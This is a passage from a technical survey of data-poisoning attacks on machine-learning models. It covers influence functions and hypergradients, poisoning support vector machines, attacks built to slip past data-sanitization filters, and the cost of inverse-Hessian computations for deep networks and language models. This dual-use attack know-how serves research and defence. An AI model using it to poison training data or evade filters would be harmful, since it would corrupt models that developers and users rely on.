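The derivation is the earlier one with ε in place of x. The mixed second derivative B, the rate at which the training gradient changes with ε, is now the gradient of the point's own loss, ∇ℓ(z, w*). If the attacker alters a point's input instead, B is 1/n times the derivative of ∇ℓ(z, w*) with respect to that input. The inverse Hessian is the same in both cases. Koh and Liang say that their training-set attack is mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based attacks, beginning with the one in "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012). That paper starts from the stationarity conditions and does not mention influence.

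Koh and Liang also treat changes that cannot be small, such as a different word in a text or a flipped label. They move a weight ε from the old point z to its replacement z′, which changes the parameters at the rate

−H⁻¹ [∇ℓ(z′, w*) − ∇ℓ(z, w*)].

The two points may be far apart, since only the weight has to be small. When they are close, the difference in brackets becomes the mixed derivative multiplied by the change in the input. Research on language models also distinguishes weight from content. For models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares reweighting an influential response with rewriting it.

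The effect on validation loss follows from one more use of the chain rule:

dL(V, w*)/dε = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, w*).

A positive value means that giving z more weight raises the loss, so the point is harmful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain this for a single test point in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. An availability attacker looks for large positive values. The sign convention differs between papers, because some, including Sindlinger and colleagues', drop the minus sign and report the effect of giving a point less weight.

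Leaving out the inverse Hessian would make the calculation much easier, but it can give the influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang tested this with logistic regression on the same 1s and 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative inner product. Many of the images that were actually harmful shared the test image's label. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training points resist a given change in the parameters. A point has more influence when it pulls the parameters in a direction where the rest of the data hardly vary, because it meets little resistance.

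The estimate can be rough when a point is a large part of the data, as in the one-parameter example. At y = 0, the poisoned point has a loss gradient of 5/6, so extra weight on it moves w* at the rate −5/36. Because the loss is a sum, removing the point means setting ε to −1, which gives a predicted w of 0.972. The true value is 1. The estimate is off because it keeps the Hessian at 6, but removing the point lowers it to 5. The linear estimate of the validation loss is worse, since it predicts a fall of 0.0231 from 0.0139, which would make a squared loss negative.

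*MathaMAGICal* (2026) defines influence as the first-order effect of the data weights on whatever the training run produces, and notes that in deep learning this derivative has no closed form because it must be taken through the training process. The definition doesn't depend on the Hessian formula −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w*), which gives the derivative when training reliably reaches a minimum that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

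### One linear system for all the poisoned points

The attacker can multiply out −Bᵀ H⁻¹ g from either end, and the order makes an enormous difference to the work. Starting with H⁻¹B means solving a separate linear system for each coordinate of each poisoned point. In the MNIST experiments of Lu and colleagues there were 1,260 poisoned images, each with 784 pixels, which would make 987,840 systems. Starting from the other end requires only one:

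H v = g.

The hypergradient for poisoned point i is then −Bᵢᵀ v, where Bᵢ is that point's mixed derivative. The same v serves every point because neither the Hessian nor the validation gradient depends on i. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this rearrangement, and Koh and Liang use it to score a whole training set against one test image. *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026) also includes it in its notation by giving the solution of the linear system its own symbol.

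If a poisoned point adds a small vector c to the gradient of the training loss, the validation loss changes by −c·v. The attacker can therefore use v to determine which components of the gradient are worth changing, in which direction and by how much, before examining any particular poisoned point.

The table Bᵢ is large, with a row for every parameter, but the attacker never has to write it out. The product Bᵢᵀ v is the rate at which the loss's slope with respect to the input changes as the parameters move along v. For a small number h, and up to the same factor of 1/n if the training loss is an average, it is approximately

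[∇ₓℓ(zᵢ, w* + hv) − ∇ₓℓ(zᵢ, w*)] / h,

which takes two ordinary gradient calculations per point.

In the one-parameter example, v is (1/6) · (−1/6) = −1/36. Multiplying v by −1, 5/3 and 5/6 and reversing the signs gives the derivatives with respect to the poisoned point's label (−1/36), input (5/108) and weight (5/216), so all three need only one division by the Hessian.

The attacker has to solve for v again whenever the model changes. In each round of Muñoz-González and colleagues' basic attack, the attacker trains the model, computes the hypergradient, moves the poisoned point a short way along it and, if necessary, brings the point back within the allowed range. The attack stops when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably. Earlier attacks optimised several poisoned points one at a time in repeated passes, which loses most of the benefit of reusing v, because every move changes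 w* and so makes v out of date. If all the points move together, each round needs only one solution of Hv = g, a system with as many unknowns as the model has parameters.

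## Poisoning convex models, where the derivative is exact

The support vector machine's loss has a kink where the implicit function theorem requires smoothness. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this problem by differentiating the trained machine's optimality conditions instead of the loss.

### One point against a support vector machine

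The trained machine gives an input x the score

f(x) = a₁y₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙyₙK(xₙ, x) + b

and predicts a class from the sign. Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1, aᵢ is the weight of training point i, b is an offset, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. (For a linear machine, K is the ordinary inner product.) At the optimum the products aᵢyᵢ add up to zero, and every training point belongs to one of three groups:

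| Group | Position | Weight aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1, clear of the margin | 0 |
| Margin support vectors | yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1, exactly on the margin | between 0 and C |
| Error support vectors | yᵢf(xᵢ) < 1, inside the margin or misclassified | C |

The learner sets the constant C, and a smaller C means stronger regularisation.

Suppose the attacker moves the poisoned point so slightly that no point changes group. The reserve points keep weight 0 and the error support vectors keep weight C, so only b and the weights of the s margin support vectors can change. These s + 1 unknowns must satisfy s + 1 equations. The margin support vectors' position at the kink is useful here, because each must stay exactly on the margin and so supplies one equation. The last equation requires the products aᵢyᵢ to still add up to zero. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose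 matrix takes the place of the Hessian in −H⁻¹B.

The right-hand side of the system is proportional to the poisoned point's own weight. If the point drifts into the reserve group, its weight is zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. Biggio and colleagues therefore start by copying a point from one class and giving it the other class's label, which usually puts it well on the wrong side. They then repeatedly retrain, compute the gradient and move the point. They keep each step small because a longer one might move points between groups, where the derivative would no longer apply. Since the inputs enter only through K, the method also works with nonlinear kernels, and the attacker still edits an actual image.

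They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images and a linear kernel. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the label flip alone. The attack straightened the bottom stroke of a 7 until the digit looked more like a 1. One image is only 1% of the training set, but a single point has unusual leverage in a set this small. When they averaged over random training sets, the error rose steadily as they added poisoned points, though it varied a good deal between runs.

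### Attacks that have to pass a filter

A defender can make poisoning harder by removing anomalous points before training. Koh and Liang, with Jacob Steinhardt, studied attacks against this defence in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Their defender discards the most anomalous 5% of each class and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest. Of the five filters they tried, one removes points far from their class average, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two averages. The other three remove points far from their nearest neighbours, points that a preliminary model fits badly, and points outside the few directions in which most of the data vary. The attacker may add 3% more points and tries to get them all past the filter.

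A theorem in the same work reduces the number of distinct points the attacker has to optimise. For a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class, any model the attacker can produce with many different poisoned points can also be produced with copies of just two, one per class, though the number of copies may have to be fractional. On the Enron spam dataset, with 4,137 training emails, the attacker then optimises two points instead of about 124. Clustering the poison also defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, because each copy has the others close by.

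The group used this idea to build three attacks. The influence attack follows the hypergradient −BᵀH⁻¹g and, after each step, moves each poisoned point to the nearest position the filters accept.

The second attack, which they call the KKT attack after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, works backwards from a model that the attacker would like the learner to end up with. To find such a "decoy" w†, the attacker trains on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test points that the clean model already found difficult. The resulting model tends to do badly on the test set without fitting the clean training data much worse. The attacker then looks for two points, z₊ and z₋, whose gradients cancel that of the clean data at w†. Leaving out the penalty term, the condition is

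∇L(D, w†) + ε₊∇ℓ(z₊, w†) + ε₋∇ℓ(z₋, w†) = 0,

where ε₊ and ε₋ are the budgets for the two classes and add up to ε. Since w† is fixed, the attacker never has to differentiate the learner's response. For the support vector machine, each choice of ε₊ and ε₋ leaves a convex problem, which standard software can solve. Researchers later extended the idea to neural networks.

The min-max attack is zero-sum. It repeatedly adds the acceptable point with the highest loss under the current model and then takes a training step. As in other zero-sum attacks, the poison may keep its high loss, and a filter can then find it. On Enron, a filter that removes badly fitted points limited the original attack to a test error of 10.0%. The improved version accepts only points with a low loss under a decoy model, so the poison moves the learner towards the decoy and becomes easy to fit as the learner approaches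 it.

The strongest attacks raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB, a set of film reviews, from 12% to 29%. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, so the 3% budget meant 750 poisoned ones. The three attacks differed most in computing time and in how much they relied on knowing the test set:

| Attack on Enron | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
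| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes to reach 17% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds to reach 17% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes to reach 23% |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one that used a GPU, and it spent most of its time computing inverse-Hessian products. The group could not run it on IMDB. A linear model of those reviews has 89,527 parameters, so its full Hessian has about eight billion entries.

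The influence attack, which uses the exact derivative, does worse than the other two attacks in the table, but the comparison is not quite fair. The group optimised the other two explicitly against the filter for badly fitted points and left the influence attack to evade it by clustering. However, they also report that the influence attack sometimes got stuck in poor local optima, even though the learner's loss was convex.

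### Why the right gradient can lead to the wrong place

A convex training loss does not make the attacker's own problem convex.

Even with an exact gradient, an attacker can end up at a poor local maximum. Suppose the learner returns the average of its data, w*. Let the clean training points average 0 and the validation points average 0.1, and let the attacker add 3% more points, all at one place between −10 and 10. Without poison, the validation loss is 0.505. Points at −10 move w* to −0.29 and raise the loss to 0.577, while points at 10 move it to 0.29 and raise the loss to only 0.518. If the attacker starts above 3.43, w* is already past 0.1, so the gradient points towards 10. Following it there raises the loss by less than a fifth as much as placing the points at −10.

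An attacker who controls one number can try both ends of its allowed range. For an image with 784 pixels, the set of allowed values has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and when the pixels interact there may be no quick way to tell which corner is best. Biggio and colleagues mapped the error surface for a two-dimensional example by training a new support vector machine for each position of the poisoned point. The surface was visibly non-convex, and their method reached a good local maximum.

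Bilevel problems remain NP-hard even if the leader's objective is linear and the follower's is a simple quadratic. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* cites work by Bard from 1991 for the general intractability, and a short construction shows where it comes from. Let the leader choose numbers x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1. The follower then chooses t₁, …, tₙ to minimise

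(t₁ − 1)² + … + (tₙ − 1)², subject to tᵢ ≤ xᵢ and tᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ.

The follower makes each tᵢ as large as the constraints allow, so tᵢ equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. This is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1, so a leader who minimises t₁ + … + tₙ can reach zero only by setting every xᵢ to 0 or 1.

Linear constraints on the leader can encode any list of logical conditions like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which becomes x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. With these constraints, the leader can reach zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, so a polynomial-time method for all bilevel problems of this kind would prove that P equals NP.

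This result concerns the worst case in a broad class, so a particular spam filter might still be easy to poison optimally, though we can only find out by trying.

### What global solvers could certify in 2026

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies small problems in which the attacker adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses their features to maximise the loss on the clean training data. The learner's regularisation penalty makes the trained model unique, so the paper replaces the inner problem with the condition that its gradient is zero, which gives an ordinary constrained optimisation problem. This replacement is exact, but the constraints contain the S-shaped logistic function and products of unknowns, which are hard for a global solver to handle.

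They remove the S-shaped function with a device from convex analysis. A training point's loss is φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), where θ is large if the model is confidently wrong about the point, and the slope of φ is the logistic function. For every number α between 0 and 1,

φ(θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0,

and the left side is zero only when α equals the slope of φ at θ. Costa and colleagues introduce one α per point and require the sum of all these gaps to be at most zero. No gap can be negative, so every gap must vanish and every α must take the correct value. With the help of the gradient condition, they write this requirement as a single convex inequality. A further change of variables, which treats each poisoned point multiplied by its α as the unknown, makes the gradient condition linear. Only some products of two unknowns remain non-convex.

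The open-source solver SCIP deals with those by branch and bound. It divides the range of the unknowns into boxes, computes an upper bound on the attacker's loss in each, and discards any box whose bound is below the loss achieved by the best attack found so far. If the highest remaining bound falls to that loss, the attack is provably optimal.

Costa and colleagues ran four versions of the method for an hour on each combination of dataset and poisoning budget, and none of the 128 runs certified an optimum. The eight datasets had 214 to 4,601 observations, the models trained on 30% of them, and the budgets ranged from 5% to 20%. The smallest problem, identifying glass fragments, had about 64 training points and three poisoned ones with nine adjustable features each. After an hour of optimizing those 27 numbers, the upper limit was still 9% above the best attack. Across all problems, the new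 formulation left gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%, while the direct one left gaps of up to 227%. Costa and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of ridge regression, a linear model with a squared penalty, that reached global optimality only on toy examples.

A wide gap may only mean that the upper limit is loose, not that a much better attack exists. The different versions found attacks of similar strength, which suggests that loose limits explain more of the gap than weak attacks do. A small gap shows that no much stronger attack exists, which attack experiments alone cannot establish. On the spam dataset at a 5% budget, no choice of poisoned features can raise the clean training loss more than about 6% above the level reached by the best attack found. This guarantee covers the loss, not the error rate, and holds only for the preset labels.

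Local search was far faster. Five random starts together took less than a second on average for every dataset except the spam one, where they took between 8 and 68 seconds. At a 5% budget, these uncertified attacks reduced the spam classifier's accuracy by 26 percentage points and a banknote classifier's by 13, but a breast-cancer classifier's by only 1.4.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) extends the local approach to learners whose penalties have kinks. Its method is used to poison the elastic net, a linear regression that penalises both the squares and the absolute values of its coefficients. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where many of the trained coefficients end up. Solla and Royset replace the kinked penalty with a smooth approximation, add a small squared penalty, and compute the hypergradient of the modified problem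 by linear algebra. The modified problem can still change slope abruptly, so at each step they combine gradients from several nearby points. They shrink both modifications as the search proceeds.

Their attacker changes the target values of existing training points but adds no new ones. The squared changes sum to at most 100, which is roughly 3% of the squared size of the targets with 50 features and 100 training points. On synthetic data, the attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to 16.8 in 34.3 seconds. The theory requires gradients at 101 nearby points per step, but using only five raised the error to 17.0 in 2.9 seconds. A random search over 2,000 perturbations raised it only to 11.3. The convergence proof guarantees a stationary point, where small changes no longer help to first order, but does not bound the error a better attack could cause.

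### Doing without the bilevel problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that an attacker may do better against linear classifiers with a heuristic than with gradient-based bilevel optimization, which takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee an optimum. Their heuristic puts poisoned points where one class is densest and labels them as the other class. A linear boundary cannot separate a small cluster from the class surrounding it, so the classifier has to misclassify either the cluster or many of its neighbours.

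The method never trains the target model. It estimates the density of a class from validation images and builds each poisoned image as a weighted sum of a few real ones, so that only the weights need optimising. Fifteen weights were enough for MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels, and 30 for CIFAR-10, where it has 3,072 values. Cinà and colleagues compared the running time with that of gradient attacks on the bilevel problem, for pairs of classes and two strengths of regularisation:

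| Data and model | Heuristic | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | 11 s | 123–168 s |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 11 s | 261–460 s |
| CIFAR-10, support vector machine | 6–7 s | 40–116 s |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 7–9 s | 6,386–17,789 s |

The reported damage was comparable, and sometimes greater when regularisation was weak. In a two-dimensional example, the heuristic selected a location far from the one selected by the bilevel objective, yet the attack still worked well.

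The timings are strong evidence against the gradient attack on small linear problems, but weaker evidence about the bilevel problem itself. Cinà and colleagues describe the slower attacks as exact solutions, but those attacks optimize a non-convex objective and may stop at a local maximum, so an attack that matches them may still fall short of the optimum. Poison also made up 20% of the final training set in the timed runs. That is a budget of 25% relative to the clean data, more than eight times what the filter-evading attacks used. The argument about straight boundaries does not apply to networks, and Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers to future work.

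The heuristic's points are also easy to find if the defender knows how they cluster. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) reports that they gather near the average of the class they invade. An ordinary nearest-neighbour filter removes isolated points, so Gulciftci and Gursoy reversed the test to flag points whose neighbours are unusually close. A second filter flagged points too near the other class's average. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each filter caught every poisoned point with no false alarms. These are best-case scores, because the researchers chose the distance thresholds that worked best on the same data and did not test an attacker who spreads the points out to avoid detection.

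## The cost of an inverse-Hessian product in a deep network

Even on a linear spam filter, the influence attack took nearly five hours, most of it spent computing inverse-Hessian products. Each product takes far more computation in a deep network, because the system Hv = g has one unknown per parameter and a deep network has many more parameters.

### Storing and inverting the matrix

ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries. At four bytes each, they fill roughly 500 terabytes, or half that if the attacker stores each symmetric pair once. Inverting a matrix with p rows takes about p³ operations, here 1.3 × 10²¹. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five months, and the attacker would have to start again after each change to the poison. For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian would fill 4 million terabytes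 and the same processor would need more than 300,000 years.

The exact calculation is feasible only for very small networks. To compare exact Hessians with approximate ones, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) used tiny networks trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers.

Several methods can find v by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by H, and a computer can do each multiplication without constructing H.

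### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody has written down

The product of the Hessian and a vector d is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along d. An attacker could estimate it from the gradients at w and w + hd, where h is a small number, as with the product Bᵢᵀv in the hypergradient. But h is hard to choose, because the curvature may change over a large step and rounding errors dominate a very small one. In 1994 Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method that takes about as much computation as this estimate.

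The method relies on automatic differentiation, which breaks a calculation into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. Forward mode works from input to output and gives the slope in one chosen direction. Reverse mode, which includes the backpropagation used to train networks, works back from the output and gives all p slopes at once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes how to combine them. A forward pass computes the slope of the loss along d, which is the number ∇L(w)·d. A reverse pass then differentiates that number with respect to every parameter, which gives Hd.

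The two-weight network from earlier is small enough to check by hand. Call its weights w₁ and w₂, so that its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The slope along d = (d₁, d₂) is

(w₁w₂ − 1)(w₂d₁ + w₁d₂).

At the minimum (1, 1), the derivatives of this expression with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both d₁ + d₂. The direction (1, 1) gives the product (2, 2), and (1, −1) gives (0, 0). These products match the eigenvalues 2 and 0 found earlier, and we did not need the four entries of the Hessian to calculate them.

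*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, lists four ways to combine forward and reverse mode to compute a Hessian-vector product. Three return the whole product at once. The fourth, which uses forward mode twice, returns only one entry at a time, so it would take 11 million passes for ResNet-18.

Estimates of the compute needed for a Hessian-vector product vary with the method and with how people count. *Rod Flow* (2026) puts it at roughly twice that of a gradient, while *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes a typical factor of five. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about 12 times the compute of a function evaluation, or about four gradients, since a gradient usually takes as much compute as about three evaluations. The vector Hd occupies 44 megabytes for ResNet-18, but reverse mode must also keep the intermediate values of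 the forward pass in memory, as ordinary training does.

These figures are per training example. The Hessian of the training loss is an average over the whole training set, so computing one exact product with it takes as long as two to five epochs of gradient computation. The attacker can instead estimate the product from a small batch, but this adds some noise.

### Conjugate gradient

If H has only positive eigenvalues, the solution of Hv = g is also the lowest point of the bowl

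q(v) = ½ v·Hv − g·v,

because the gradient of q is Hv − g. Any method that minimises q therefore solves the system.

Conjugate gradient is the classic choice. It starts at v = 0 and keeps two other vectors, the remaining error r = g − Hv and a search direction d. Both equal g at the start. Each iteration computes one product, Hd, and then makes four updates:

1. Compute the step length a = (r·r) / (d·Hd), which takes v to the lowest point along d.
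2. Replace v with v + ad.
3. Replace r with r − aHd.
4. Replace d with r + bd, where b is the new value of r·r divided by the old one.

The last update sets a direction that doesn't undo the progress along earlier ones. In exact arithmetic the method finishes in at most p iterations, and in fewer if some eigenvalues are equal. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and g = (1, 1). The first iteration moves v to about (0.02, 0.02), and the second reaches the exact answer, (0.01, 100).

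A network's Hessian has far too many distinct eigenvalues to run conjugate gradient to an exact solution, so the attacker stops early. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows, at worst, with the square root of the condition number κ. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* gives an upper bound of this kind. For κ = 10,000 and an error of 1%, the bound is about 2,900 Hessian-vector products, though real problems often need fewer.

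The main weakness of conjugate gradient is its sensitivity to noise. Each direction depends on all the earlier ones, so errors from small batches carry into later directions, and computing exact Hessian-vector products requires the whole training set. Koh and Liang found a simpler stochastic method significantly faster. Conjugate gradient also assumes positive curvature, because q has no minimum if H has a negative eigenvalue.

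### The Neumann series and LiSSA

The simpler method comes from the geometric series. For a number s between 0 and 2,

1/s = 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …,

and the same formula, called the Neumann series, holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. The attacker scales H by a small step size η to bring it into range, and adds up the terms by repeating

v ← v − η(Hv − g),

starting from v = 0. This is gradient descent on q. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, every step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs.

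LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm) runs this recursion but estimates the Hessian from a fresh random batch at each step. Koh and Liang tested it on logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, using one training example per step for 5,000 steps and averaging ten runs. The estimates closely matched retraining, although the ten runs together drew only 50,000 examples from a training set of 55,000. One run was enough to identify the most influential points. On the Iris networks, Basu and colleagues found that stochastic estimates matched retraining slightly less closely than exact ones, with a larger gap in deeper networks.

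The steepest direction limits the step size, just as it does in training, and the flattest direction determines how long the recursion takes. With eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the solution is exact in the steep direction after one step. In the flat direction, each step removes 0.01% of the remaining error, so reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000 steps. In general, this reduction takes about 4.6κ steps, which grows much faster than the √κ in the bound for conjugate gradient.

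A negative eigenvalue makes the recursion diverge. If the flat direction had curvature −0.01, the same 46,000 steps would multiply the error by about 100.

### What damping saves and what it changes

Damping adds a small multiple γ of the identity matrix to H, which raises every eigenvalue by γ. Negative eigenvalues smaller than γ in magnitude become positive, and the recursion converges faster in flat directions. In the example, damping of 0.1 changes the eigenvalues to 100.1 and 0.11, and the recursion needs about 4,200 steps instead of 46,000.

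But with damping, the computation converges to a different answer. The flat entry of the inverse falls from 100 to about 9, while the steep entry hardly changes. An attacker who uses the damped inverse will underestimate by a factor of 11 how far the poison can push the model in the flat direction, where the model moves most easily.

Bae and colleagues explain that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½γ‖w − w*‖² on moving away from the trained parameters w*. The damped calculation therefore predicts the learner's response under this penalty, which ordinary retraining does not include.

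Stopping the recursion after J steps has nearly the same effect as adding damping of about 1/(ηJ), as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. In the undamped example, this implied damping is 0.1 after 1,000 steps, and the flat entry has reached 9.5, close to the 9.1 that explicit damping gives. The attacker can do the extra computation that the flat directions require or leave most of them out, and a short run leaves most of them out even if the attacker sets no damping.

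Flat directions improve influence estimates in practice. Wang and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and tested how well influence estimates predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data. Keeping only the steeper directions made the predictions worse. As the recursion continued, the predictions kept improving after the steep directions had converged, because the flatter ones were still converging.

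They also found plain LiSSA hard to tune. The best step size was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was very sensitive to it. Rescaling each step with a Kronecker approximation of the curvature usually made LiSSA converge within 200 steps, with a step size of 0.01 throughout.

*The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) uses the network's layers to compute inverse-Hessian products without an iterative solver, in time that grows linearly with depth. This is faster than the naive method on deep, narrow networks, but modern networks are typically wide and have relatively few layers.

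### Choosing LiSSA's settings

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, replaced trial and error with rules for the three settings. They work with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. For the usual classification loss it has no negative eigenvalues. If s is its largest eigenvalue and its trace is the sum of all of them, the rules are:

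- The step size is 1/(s + γ).
- The batch contains at least 2 × trace/s examples.
- The number of steps is about 2(s + γ)/γ.

A small batch can have much sharper curvature than the full training set, so a step size that is safe for the full set may overshoot on individual batches. Klochkov and Liu construct a case in which convergence is not guaranteed for this reason.

Neither s nor the trace requires the full matrix. The average of x·Hx over random vectors x gives the trace, and a random projection to a much smaller matrix gives the largest eigenvalue. Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Two of the forward passes measure how the outputs change when the parameters are shifted slightly in opposite directions. The third forward pass and the backward pass carry the result back to the parameters. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, each product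 takes about 1.7 times as long as a gradient.

For damping of 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend the following settings:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Smallest batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
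| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

(The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a misprint, since the rule gives about 90.) The last three are language models, which process text in short pieces called tokens, and an ordinary passage contains more than 200 tokens. Klochkov and Liu's code can run LiSSA on a 7-billion-parameter model with four A100 GPUs.

Klochkov and Liu tested the batch rule on ResNet-18 with runs of 1,000 steps. Influence estimates settled faster with batches of 100 or 200 images than with batches of 10, even when they averaged ten runs of the smallest batches to match the amount of data used with batches of 100. They also compared LiSSA with a form of retraining that keeps the model close to its original parameters and predictions, using 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images the two results agreed, and for others both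 were close to zero. For a third group both were large but disagreed, which they attribute to retraining moving the model too far for a quadratic approximation.

These low step counts depend on very heavy damping. ResNet-18's average eigenvalue is 0.0013, nearly 4,000 times smaller than the damping of 5. The trace implies that at most about 3,000 of its 11 million directions have curvature above 5. In almost all the others, the damped inverse just divides the gradient by 5, so the result is close to the plain gradient with its components in the highest-curvature directions reduced. With Koh and Liang's damping of 0.01, which they used for a network of 2,616 parameters, the same rule gives 54,000 steps for ResNet-18. The recommended counts also leave roughly a tenth of the starting error in the flattest directions.

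### Why an attack costs more than an audit

An auditor looks for the training examples behind a particular prediction, using one fixed trained model. For each prediction, they solve one linear system for v and compare v with the gradient of every training example. At heavy damping, the comparison, which takes one pass over the data, takes more compute than solving the system.

An attacker has to train the model further and solve a new linear system after every change to the data. Koh and Liang's attack, which targeted individual test images, retrained after each of 100 steps. This was feasible because they retrained only the top layer of the network.

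Let c be the time for one gradient on one example. The total cost of an attack is roughly

Q · R · c · (E·n + k·J·b + n_V + 2m).

The first term in brackets covers training for E epochs on n examples. The second covers solving the linear system in J steps, with batches of b examples and Hessian-vector products that each take as much computation as k gradients. The validation gradient takes n_V gradients, and the last step takes two gradients for each of the m poisoned points that move together. The attacker repeats all of this for R outer steps. Q is the number of groups of poisoned points that are optimised separately. It is 1 if all the points move at once, and it equals the number of poisoned points in older attacks that optimise one point at a time.

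Consider a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, with a poisoning budget of 3%, 50,000 validation images and k = 2. Each outer step then has these costs:

| Part of one outer step | Cost in single-image gradients |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch for 90 epochs | 108,000,000 |
| Continuing from the previous model for one epoch | 1,200,000 |
| Linear system, damping 5 (150 steps) | 30,000 |
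| Linear system, damping 0.01 (54,000 steps) | 10,800,000 |
| Validation gradient | 50,000 |
| Hypergradients for 36,000 poisoned images | 72,000 |

With 100 outer steps, an attacker who retrains from scratch at each step needs the compute of about 100 full training runs. Continuing from the previous model with heavy damping takes little more than one run's worth. With light damping it takes about 11, nearly all of it to solve the linear systems. If the attacker optimises the images one at a time, even the version that uses the least compute needs more than 40,000 training runs' worth.

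Time is a bigger obstacle than memory for this kind of attack. Mehra and Hamm (2019) note in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* that the approximate-inverse method only stores vectors the size of the model and of the attacker's variables, however many steps it takes. Differentiating through the training run needs memory that grows with the length of the run. In their main experiments with the approximate-inverse method, they allowed 20 training updates and 20 solver updates per outer step. On synthetic problems with a singular Hessian, the method failed to reach the true solution even with damping.

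How far an attacker can cut the inner steps is partly an empirical question. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, tested this on a linear classifier of MNIST digits, whose penalised loss is convex. Their attacker added limited noise to 9,000 of the 45,000 training images. Every run had a budget of 2 million single-image gradients and Hessian-vector products, and they tried 200 random settings for each method. The best settings were:

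| Method | Training steps per outer step | Solver steps per outer step | Test accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 2,477 | 76.78% |
| Amigo | 155 | 155 | 78.01% |
| BSGM | 287 | 287 | 78.05% |
| Single-step ALSET, full training set | 1 | 1 | 83.03% |
| Single-step ALSET, batches of 90 | 1 | 1 | 90.75% |
| ALSET, batches of 90 | 1 | 85 | 90.89% |

The strongest attack used about 260,000 of its 2 million calculations on each outer step, so it could change the poison only about seven times. Attacks that trained on a single small batch between changes could make many more changes but did much less damage. Using the full training set for that one training step made up part of the difference.

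StochBiO and Amigo also start each round of training from the previous model, and Amigo starts each linear solve from the previous solution. BSGM starts both from scratch and did almost as well, so on this problem the number of inner steps mattered more than the starting point. Grazzi and colleagues' theoretical bounds suggest that harder problems would need much more computation. The bounds on total computation grow with the fourth or fifth power of the condition number for exact gradients, and with at least the ninth power for random batches. These are worst-case bounds, but they assume a training loss with a single minimum, which a deep network does not have.

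## Why influence estimates are often wrong for deep networks

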